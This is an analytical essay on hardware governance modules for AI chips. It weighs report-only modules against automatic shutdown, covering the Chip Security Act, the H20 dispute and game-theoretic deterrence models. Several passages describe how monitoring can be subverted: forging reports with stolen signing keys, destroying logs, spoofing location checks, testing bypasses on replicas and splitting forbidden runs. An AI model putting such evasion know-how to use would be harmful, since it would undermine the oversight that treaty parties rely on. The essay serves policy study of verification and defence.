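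To forge a report, an attacker needs a module's signing key. With it, they could report a violation that never happened or keep sending "all OK" signals from a module that someone has opened. If each module has its own key, a stolen key can forge only that module's reports, and other evidence, such as power measurements or network records, may contradict them. A flaw that exposed every module's key would be much more serious, because the verifier could no longer tell which reports were real.

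A saboteur can also attack the records. Setting off the tamper response may erase the signing key, and damaging the storage may destroy the logs. Chained hashes show that a record is missing but cannot recover what it contained. The host then cannot prove that it complied during the period those records covered, even if it followed every rule. Copying the records to a second device would reduce this risk, but the host would have to trust that device with them too.

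False reports could still stop the accelerators if the agreement obliges the host to switch them off until inspectors have explained an alarm. A saboteur who provokes an alarm would then cause the same outage as an automatic shutdown, but more slowly. Repeated false reports could also destroy confidence in the module. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that restraining AI development becomes infeasible if states cannot trust monitoring to withstand subversion, so a saboteur might be able to end the agreement just by discrediting the monitoring evidence. Under a report-only response, the parties at least have a chance to recognise a sudden burst of alarms as possible sabotage before they switch anything off.

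## Why do states object to a shutdown others control?

The host would still have reason to object to a shutdown that no saboteur could trigger, because it would be giving foreign governments a lawful way to stop its accelerators, or at least a say in when they stop. If the host's hospitals, factories or air defences relied on those accelerators, the foreign governments would gain power over services that have nothing to do with the agreement.

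The ability to stop the accelerators gives a rival leverage even if it never uses it. Suppose a rival can stop the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators, and during a trade dispute the host sees a 10% chance of a 90-day stoppage. At the B200 rental price, each day would cost about $23 million, so the expected loss is

0.1 × 90 × $23 million = $207 million.

On these figures, the host should be willing to make concessions worth up to $207 million to remove the threat. The true amount could be much higher, because rental prices don't include the harm to patients and military readiness.

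Ukraine's dispute with SpaceX over the Starshield satellite network illustrates how a state that relies on equipment controlled from abroad may struggle to establish whether anyone has restricted it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy blames curbs on the network for hampering Ukraine's drone defences, while SpaceX denies throttling it.

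### Being stopped and being watched

The main sovereignty objection to a report-only module is surveillance, because its messages could reveal where a state keeps its accelerators, when it uses them and perhaps what it uses them for. Even the location of a military data centre may be secret.

Designers can reduce surveillance by limiting what the module sends, for example to hashes and short verdicts. Such limits do not prevent a shutdown, because an order to stop takes only one bit and refusing to renew a licence takes no message at all. Guaranteeing the host a minimum of computing power would make a shutdown less harmful but would not reduce surveillance.

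An automatic shutdown also takes away in advance some of the host's freedom to break an agreement, while reporting leaves it intact. States often accept limits by treaty, but they can usually still break the treaty and face the consequences, as North Korea did when it removed the IAEA's seals. The verifier wants a shutdown because it restricts this freedom, so better engineering cannot fully resolve the disagreement.

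Surveillance can also lead to a loss of control. A list of accelerator locations would help an enemy choose targets, and a foreign government might respond to an unwelcome report by blocking further chip sales.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China raised both concerns in July 2025 over the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks". A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US government had reversed a restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier.

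In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked the company for an explanation and supporting evidence, citing Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

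Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. The following week it published its post against kill switches, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In the post, Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It rejects a comparison with features that let people wipe a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them.

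Part of this argument is about controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, so it would not apply to a module that the host had helped to build. The comparison with the parking brake still applies, because a driver who knows about the remote control can still be stranded.

Neither side proved its case in public. The regulator's statement did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20, and the technology's maturity does not show that this chip contains it. Nvidia denied the claim without providing an independent examination. Chinese commentators were also cautious, and CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports their view that the risks, "if validated", would badly damage Nvidia's business. The claim would be easier to prove than to disprove, because one demonstration could show that a chip has a remote switch, but no practical number of tests could rule out one hidden among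 tens of billions of transistors.

Since then, Nvidia has moved towards location checks. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. A year later, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips were. Neither measure switches chips off, so both are compatible with Nvidia's position on kill switches, but they introduce some of the tracking that the Chinese regulator had complained about.

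### What the Chip Security Act would require

The lawmakers the regulator meant were probably the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions in May 2025. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would add a later version to the annual defence bill. That version would apply to exported AI chips for data centres. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip.

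Despite the name, the mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The department could accept any of the following:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US company, or another entity the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server;
- other methods that give strong evidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

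A location check can use the speed of light to limit how far away the chip is. If a signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km.

Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. The check gives a rough location but cannot stop the chip.

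The department's final rule could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. The rule would have to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. The only response is a report to the US government.

Huizenga's June text of the bill does not forbid the department from requiring a kill switch. It says only that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, however, describes the bill as ruling out a kill switch. The text also lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use. A suspicious foreign buyer could read this as leaving room for disablement, although the clause on kill switches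 suggests that the drafters did not intend it.

The requirements would explicitly let the department record the location and current user of every exported chip they cover. They would not apply to chips inside the United States, so only foreign hosts would be monitored under them. A module covering both rivals' data centres would at least be reciprocal.

### How the bill has changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The mechanisms in that version could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office estimates the bill would cost the government $12 million by 2031, mainly for ten more employees.

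The June text is weaker on reporting than the March version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version as calling for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, but the June text says "may include". Rehman, who writes without legal experience, also objects that the deadline for the first mechanisms has grown from 180 days to a year and that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice.

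The Chip Security Act's fate depends on the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction to a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's remained stalled, according to MeriTalk. In November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final package, but Congress had not yet settled the text.

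### Industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

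Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. CSIS, which criticises the bill, estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. But companies would also have to pay for audits and compliance staff.

The practical objections are more serious. Some data centres have no internet connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal does not prove smuggling. A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is used. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve either an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

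If a location check relies only on the maximum distance, a smuggler who adds delays to fake a location would backfire, because a delay makes the chip appear further away. Critics also worry about this tactic, but a smuggler would do better to steal the chip's signing key and answer from a computer near the server.

Sponsors argue that location checks would help foreign buyers as well as the United States. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), in the version published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, says that better detection of smuggling could permit more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partners. Huizenga says in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill scales up existing best practices and benefits from industry feedback. Supporters add that the checks do not slow the chips down or collect users'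 data. These replies address the fear of a shutdown better than the fear of surveillance, since a government may want to keep its chips' location secret even if its users' data are safe.

Foster also plans to introduce a bill that would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect. Refusing a licence could then keep a chip from being used, so foreign buyers have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to control.

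The evidence on how other states would react is indirect. CSIS says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter jet, for reasons including concerns about US control through the jet's software, rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. CSIS expects some chip buyers to look for more neutral suppliers for similar reasons, perhaps in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. But there are few alternatives to the leading AI chips, so a state that dislikes the controls might buy the chips anyway.

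### A government order to stop an AI model

A separate US bill from July 2026 concerns AI models instead of chips. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down a model or shut it off, according to James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. It exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

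Under the controls that the headline calls kill switches, a government official decides that the model must slow down or stop, and the company carries out the order. In a fail-safe shutdown, the hardware responds automatically to conditions the parties agreed on in advance, so no one has to make that decision at the time.

| Proposal | Who or what triggers the response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | A failed check | Companies may have to report it; the chip keeps running |
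| Foster's planned bill | A missing licence | The chip cannot connect |
| July 2026 bill on AI models | A government order | The company slows down or stops the model |
| Joint module with fail-safe shutdown | Tampering, a violation or a loss of the ability to check | The accelerators stop automatically |

A state that refuses a governance module but rents its AI from an American company is still exposed to decisions by the US government. If the government ordered the company to shut off a model, foreign customers would lose access to it, which could disrupt services abroad. Such an order would not infringe another state's sovereignty in the way a foreign-controlled module might.

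### Does joint construction answer the objection?

One reply that designers of governance modules can give to the sovereignty objection is to publish the design. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source, with a guarantee processor that outsiders can audit. In the H20 dispute, the Chinese regulator had to ask Nvidia for evidence. With an open design, the regulator's own engineers could examine the circuits and the code that determines when an accelerator stops. They would still have to check that the delivered hardware matches the design, for instance by imaging a random sample, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

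An open design can greatly reduce the fear of a secret switch, but it does much less to ease concern about a known one, because the host still depends on whoever can use it.

Publishing the rules limits how the parties can use a known shutdown switch. If the module stops accelerators only when a training run exceeds an agreed limit, no government can legitimately use it to win a trade dispute. But this protection lasts only as long as the rules do. If the module needs regular updates, a state that can veto them regains its leverage. Some rules are also open to dispute. For example, the parties may disagree about whether a scientific computation counts as AI training, and whoever decides has power over the host.

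Leaving out remote commands is the most direct answer to this objection, because no foreign official could then order a shutdown. But the parties would also lose control over missing accelerators and security fixes.

If the parties want to keep remote commands, joint control divides the power between them. Two rivals that monitor each other may show some restraint, since each can retaliate if the other abuses its power. That restraint is weaker if one side depends on its accelerators more than the other. Suppose state A has a million monitored accelerators and state B has 100,000. At the B200 rental price, stopping both fleets would cost A about $228 million a day and B about $23 million. B could threaten a mutual shutdown because A would lose ten times as much, at least in rental value.

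A third state that buys accelerators containing the module is in an even weaker position. If the United States and China must both sign its licences, either can stop its accelerators by refusing. If one signature is enough, the accelerators stop only when both refuse, but a friendly signatory can help the third state escape the rules. In both cases, the buyer still depends on foreign decisions, even though building the module jointly reassures the states that built it.

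Giving the third state its own signature would help only if the others could not override it. The third state would then have the same power to obstruct that makes vetoes dangerous. A report-only module would avoid this conflict because the third state would have to disclose information but would keep control of its accelerators. It would still need a say in what the module reports and to whom.

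## Does automatic shutdown deter cheating better than reporting?

A host that keeps control of its accelerators can also use them to break the agreement. If automatic shutdown deters this much better than a report, the parties might accept the risk of false alarms and sabotage, and the loss of sovereignty. Whether shutdown deters much better depends partly on the hardware and partly on what each state expects the other to do after a violation.

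### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that an attack will probably fail. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* compares it to securing a car so that thieves look for an easier target. Deterrence by punishment means convincing the opponent that their losses from the response will outweigh their gains from the attack. Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) models how a defender might divide its military resources between denial, which mainly raises the chance of stopping an attack, and punishment, which increases the attacker's losses.

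An automatic shutdown works mainly by denying the host a model, because the accelerators stop if the host starts a forbidden training run. A report doesn't stop the run, so it deters only through what the other parties might do next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists options including breaking the rules in return, sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks.

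A shutdown can also serve as a punishment. A rival that refuses every licence after a violation stops the host's lawful work as well as the forbidden run. Aarne and Petrie describe rivals' power to disable each other's accelerators as a less explosive variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under that strategy, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

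### When the risk of being caught is enough

The idea of a covert adversary, which cheats only if it is likely to go undetected, comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell give each protocol a "deterrence factor", the minimum chance that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. Their basic protocol has a factor of one half, and a version that needs more computing reaches nine tenths. Cheating can still succeed against either version, but both need far less computing than a protocol secure against every kind of attack.

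Cankaya applies this reasoning to AI agreements. Let *q* be the chance of detection, *L* the cost to the cheater of being caught, and *G* the expected gain from cheating. The agreement deters cheating if

*q* × *L* > *G*.

If inspectors randomly check one device in a thousand, a host that alters 1,000 devices has a 63% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed about 1.6 times the gain (1 / 0.63) to deter it. A host that alters a single device to steal a model has only a 0.1% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 times the gain.

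Aumann and Lindell also require that a protocol never accuse an honest party. A governance module cannot meet that standard, because its sensors raise false alarms. If the host can pass off half of the real violations that inspectors find as false alarms, its effective risk of being penalized in the 1,000-device case falls to about 32%, and the penalty has to be 3.2 times the gain.

An overt adversary doesn't care about staying hidden. Its tampering is certain to be detected, so better sensors won't help deter it, and deterrence depends only on the size of the response.

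### What happens after detection

The covert-adversary condition leaves open whether anyone will impose the penalty, a problem Iklé raised in 1961 when he asked, "after detection—what?" A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he had argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews Iklé's argument about how to deter violations of arms control agreements. Iklé expected sanctions to be hard to sustain, because the injured country might have other policies it valued more. He also doubted that merely restoring the military balance that would have existed without the agreement would deter cheating, since a cheater would gain if undetected and be no worse off than before if caught. He summarised this as "heads you lose, tails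 we're even". He thought a threat to build up forces beyond the old balance would deter more, but the injured country would have to accept both the expense and a sharper arms race.

Roberts, writing four decades later, found a mixed record. The US negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's behaviour in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But states have little reason to help punish a violation that does not threaten them, and some find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. A signed report from a module that both sides designed and built would be harder to dismiss than a rival's intelligence claim, but it would not give a reluctant government a reason to act.

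### What a shutdown adds

An automatic shutdown requires no enforcement decision after a violation, because the parties agreed to it while they were still cooperating. Enforcement of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, goes through the IAEA and the UN Security Council, as Al Ramiah and colleagues describe. They note that not all states have recognised North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty, and that states still debate the withdrawal's legal status. For AI, they suggest revoking offline licences or having chips deactivate themselves at a fixed limit.

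Shutdown has a second advantage when accelerators disappear. If a report-only module stops sending signals, this can reveal that the accelerator is missing, but not where it is or how it is being used. A state that claims to have lost accelerators may be using them in secret. According to Aarne and Petrie, this excuse is plausible only if some accelerators really do go missing, so better stock control would weaken it.

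Even a loss rate of 1% a year could matter. A state with a million accelerators would report 10,000 missing each year, enough for a data centre drawing roughly 10 megawatts if they are similar to Nvidia's H100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above that size but may miss smaller ones. Records of existing chips are also poor. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Those chips contain no governance module, so neither automatic shutdown nor reporting would work on them.

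If a batch of accelerators with modules goes missing, the authoriser can let their licences lapse. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), that prospect would discourage diversion. A module with fixed rules could refuse forbidden work wherever it was, even if nobody knew the accelerator was missing.

However, an attacker also has the most time at a hidden site, where no inspector will visit and engineers can practise on one module after another until they find a way in. Aarne and Petrie accept that the parties would probably still need some tracking and inspection, because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection of an unsupervised device.

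The remaining argument for automatic shutdown is that it would make banned methods harder to resume if an agreement collapsed. Under a report-only agreement, both sides hold large numbers of unrestricted accelerators, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". If one side walks out, both can immediately use this hardware for the methods they had banned, including unsafe ones. If the modules enforce the rules, a state that leaves still has to defeat the modules or build new chips without them, and building new chips would give the others time to react.

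### Why reporting may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that agreements based on verification are probably more stable than those based on enforced rules, because the restrictions that slow a defector also slow its victim.

Under a report-only agreement, a state that detects cheating can abandon the rules the same day and use all of its accelerators, so the cheater's head start lasts about as long as detection takes. Under enforced rules, the cheater may have spent years secretly developing a way around the modules. When it uses that method, its rival's modules still work and still restrict the rival. The rival must then find a flaw of its own or get the rules changed, and the cheater may be able to veto the change.

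### The stability model

Aarne and Petrie support their conclusion with a simple model of two equal states. If both keep to the agreement, each receives 1. If either defects, the agreement collapses and both race to develop AI. With probability P(doom), the race ends in catastrophe and both receive 0. Otherwise, the winner receives U(W) and the loser receives 0. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

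Defecting is then worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and cooperation holds if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 as their main example. Rearranging the condition gives

P(W|D) < 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74.

A state would therefore defect only if going first gave it roughly three-to-one odds of winning. Other values change the limit considerably:

| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | Cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
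|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

In an even race, each state has a 0.5 chance of winning. If winning is worth three times as much as cooperating, the agreement fails at a 10% risk of catastrophe even if going first brings no advantage.

The evidence for the inputs is thin. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They double this because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous and could cause lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers. The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put it between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it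 near 1. For P(W|D), they judge only that quick detection would probably keep it below 0.74.

The appendix, as published in April 2025, also contains an error. It gives 1/U(W) as the P(doom) above which cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality gives a different threshold, 1 − 1/U(W). The two agree only when U(W) is 2. At 1.5, the printed threshold is 67% instead of 33%. At 3, it is 33% instead of 67%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a 40% risk was enough to prevent defection. The error does not affect the 0.74 limit.

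### What the model leaves out about breaking enforcement

The model starts once a state has defected, but under enforced rules a state first has to try to defeat the modules, and it may fail. We can extend the model to include this attempt by keeping the values from the main example and assuming that a working method gives the cheater a 90% chance of winning. Success is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215, a gain of 0.215 over cooperating. If the rival discovers the attempt first and both states race from an even start, the would-be cheater gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, a loss of 0.325. If the attempt fails unnoticed, the state still gets the cooperation payoff of 1.

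Let *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the rival discovers it first. Trying pays if

*s* × 0.215 > *c* × 0.325,

that is, if *c* is less than about two-thirds of *s*. Even a module that resists 95% of attempts would not deter them if the rival discovered only 1%.

The risk of discovery could easily be that low. Cankaya points out that attackers can test their methods in secret on replicas and use only the reliable ones. A state that helped design the module would have everything it needed to build replicas. Denial therefore still depends on detection, including intelligence on research done far from any monitored data centre.

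### If losing is better than catastrophe

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that valuing defeat the same as nuclear war or human extinction is unrealistic. Suppose that losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0. In the main example, the condition becomes

0.9 × (1.5 × P(W|D) + 0.5 × (1 − P(W|D))) < 1,

and the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.61. A state that could live with defeat has less to fear from a race, so it needs a smaller advantage to start one.

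Assuming that losing is worth nothing also makes retaliation look more certain than it is, because a state that discovers cheating then has no reason not to race. If the state could bear losing and racing might be fatal, it may prefer to do nothing, and the cheater may expect this.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models that choice directly. Two countries have agreed to pause AI development, and each can secretly resume. Gan assigns illustrative values to the four outcomes for each country:

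| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

A cheater gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 from a secret advance if nobody responds. If caught, the cheater loses 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, because the rival resumes development too. The covert-adversary condition requires a detection chance of at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. These values exclude the cost of monitoring. They also exclude false alarms, because Gan assumes that every finding is true.

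The threat to resume is credible here because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But these values assume that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's example. If that risk were 80% and everything else stayed the same, racing would be worth −0.2, so the injured country would keep waiting and no amount of monitoring would deter the cheater. Gan finds the same problem with the risks in the underlying AI scenario, where the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile at 10.4 months.

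The more dangerous an AI race would be, the more both sides want an agreement, but the less believable it is that either would restart the race to punish cheating. A module that blocks the forbidden run does not depend on the injured state carrying out that threat. This is a better argument for automatic shutdown than the slowness of politics. The injured state could also use sanctions or sabotage without restarting the race, though the threat to strike data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues describe carries its own risk of war.

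*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only because it fears the other will. If leaders understand this, fear of the conflict that would result from racing may be enough to enforce restraint. Reports would suit this situation because they reassure each side that the other is complying. In Gan's case, by contrast, each country would most like to advance without the other responding. Aarne and Petrie's inequality separates the two cases. When the quantity in it is below 1, a state that expects the other to comply does not want to defect.

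### Unequal states and shrinking time

A leading state may have less reason to join. With Aarne and Petrie's main values, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race would refuse an agreement, because the limit is 74%. They say such a state might still accept, and it would if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker state offered concessions that raised the value of the agreement from 1 to at least 1.08.

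Once an agreement exists, however, it can be harder to keep when the two countries are nearly equal. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader. That gives the leader up to a year to detect cheating and respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which in this example would cost more than either country would gain from the agreement.

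The time available also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while catch-up takes at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues, without a formal model, that rising computing power and better algorithms probably make it impossible to prevent violations indefinitely.

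Delays in responding bring that date forward. If the injured country needs one month to restart its own programme, Gan's agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. A report-only module would leave that country's accelerators ready to use. A module that enforced the pause would also block the restart, so the time needed to unlock it would count as delay. Gan does not model such a module, which could also slow the cheater and so help the agreement last longer. The net effect depends on which side gets free of its restrictions first.

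Deterrence through reporting also has limits. Gan's 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what they would be willing to pay for. If one success could be disastrous, they have reason to want some denial as well.

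### If a few hours of cheating were decisive

Aarne and Petrie prefer verification, with one exception. A report-only agreement would be dangerous if a state could gain a decisive advantage or cause catastrophic damage by breaking the rules for a short time, because the others would have no chance to respond. They add that if verification works in near real time, the cheater might have to succeed within hours. In April 2025 they did not consider such rapid success particularly plausible.

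AI has become much more capable since then, but training a stronger model still takes time, so a lead of a few hours is not automatically decisive. In Gan's model, from November 2026, decisive leads are measured in months. Its full-speed scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with the second half of that progress taking only about three months. That pace would make slow inspections inadequate, but a few extra hours of training would still gain a state little.

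Misusing an existing model could be much quicker. A state might launch an attack with a powerful model that the agreement lets it hold only for approved purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible "superweapons" includes an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Stronger models have made such a weapon more plausible since early 2025. But Hendrycks and colleagues class it among weapons that would leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact, so a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate. They treat weapons that would remove that deterrent as a separate, more speculative possibility.

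Even if hours did matter, some automatic shutdowns would be too slow. An operating licence that lasts for days would expire after the attack was over. The module would have to detect the forbidden use and block it before it began, but the chip's workload in an attack may closely resemble permitted work.

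## Are there workable responses between reporting and shutdown?

A module that detects tampering can do more than report it while still leaving the accelerator running. It can erase a key, withhold a signature, block one job, cut a network link or reduce the accelerator's speed. Which of these is enough depends on what the parties want to prevent and how quickly it could happen.

### How long the parties can wait

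*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, provides a useful yardstick. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². By its estimate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. With more accelerators, the time shrinks in proportion, provided that they are connected well enough to work together:

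| H100s outside the module's control | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 8 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours |

Under a rule about training, 10,000 accelerators that stop reporting are an emergency, but a single enclosure is not. Stealing a model is much faster than training one. Someone could copy a 500-gigabyte model out of the building in under seven minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

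### Erasing secrets

If Petrie and colleagues' standard tamper response erases the secrets in time, an intruder finds neither a readable model nor a key for forging attestations. The accelerator still works. After a false alarm, the host loses the job's progress since its last saved state, and the module needs an inspection and new keys.

Erasing a module's private key can also keep its accelerators out of large jobs. In Petrie and Aarne's encrypted-cluster protocol, a module needs this key to read its neighbours' data, so without it the accelerators cannot join a new job with others that follow the protocol.

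The host could still use those accelerators on their own, or open many enclosures and connect the accelerators with ordinary network cards. Erasure also comes too late if the intruder has already copied the key, and it does not protect an unencrypted copy of the model stored elsewhere.

### Withholding attestation

Petrie and colleagues describe how a host could use attestations for "compute accounting". The host adds up the work and idle time its accelerators have attested to, and shows that too little capacity remains for a forbidden run. A module that withholds its attestation leaves a gap in these accounts.

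The verifier can tolerate small gaps. The unexplained capacity of an enclosure of eight H100s takes about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A false alarm does the host little harm, because the accelerators keep running and the module can start signing again.

But the response does not work against a host that no longer wants to prove anything or an intruder who has the module's key.

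### Refusing only the forbidden workload

An intact module can block one job and run everything else, if it can recognise the job. The simplest approach that Petrie and Aarne consider is to classify jobs by outward signs such as power use, memory patterns and traffic between accelerators. The host does not have to change its software, but the classifier will make mistakes.

When the classifier blocks a permitted job, the host may not want to reveal that job to prove it was permitted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the host could instead construct a small, harmless job that triggers the same mistake. A host that does not mind being caught can alter a forbidden job until the classifier accepts it, although the changes may make the job less efficient. This is riskier for a host that wants to stay hidden, because the parties could later run a better classifier on the old logs.

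More reliable checks require the host to declare its computations. If the host declares a whole job in advance, the guarantee processor can check the job before it starts. This does not work for every model. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The processor would have to log such operations as they happened and check the log periodically, so part of a forbidden job would run before the processor blocked it.

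The log would also be large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte per second for a job on 100,000 of them. They recommend this kind of logging as the focus of ambitious research but do not consider it ready to deploy.

A host could also split a forbidden run into several permitted ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest slowing this down by delaying outside data before it enters the accelerators. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and more than two years.

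### Cutting links and slowing down

Cutting links can prevent large training runs even if the module does not identify what the accelerators are computing. With current methods, training requires accelerators to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry a model's answers but not the updates that accelerators exchange during training.

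Data centres could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and the verifier would not need to see the host's code. The main threat is progress in distributed training, which spreads a run across groups of chips with slow connections between them.

How much disruption cutting a link causes depends on where the link is. Cutting the links between servers stalls a large job, just as stopping the accelerators would. Cutting the building's outside connection lets a local training job continue but interrupts any service for outside users. Of the two, cutting the outside connection is the one that helps against theft, and a device at the edge of the building can do it even if an intruder controls the module.

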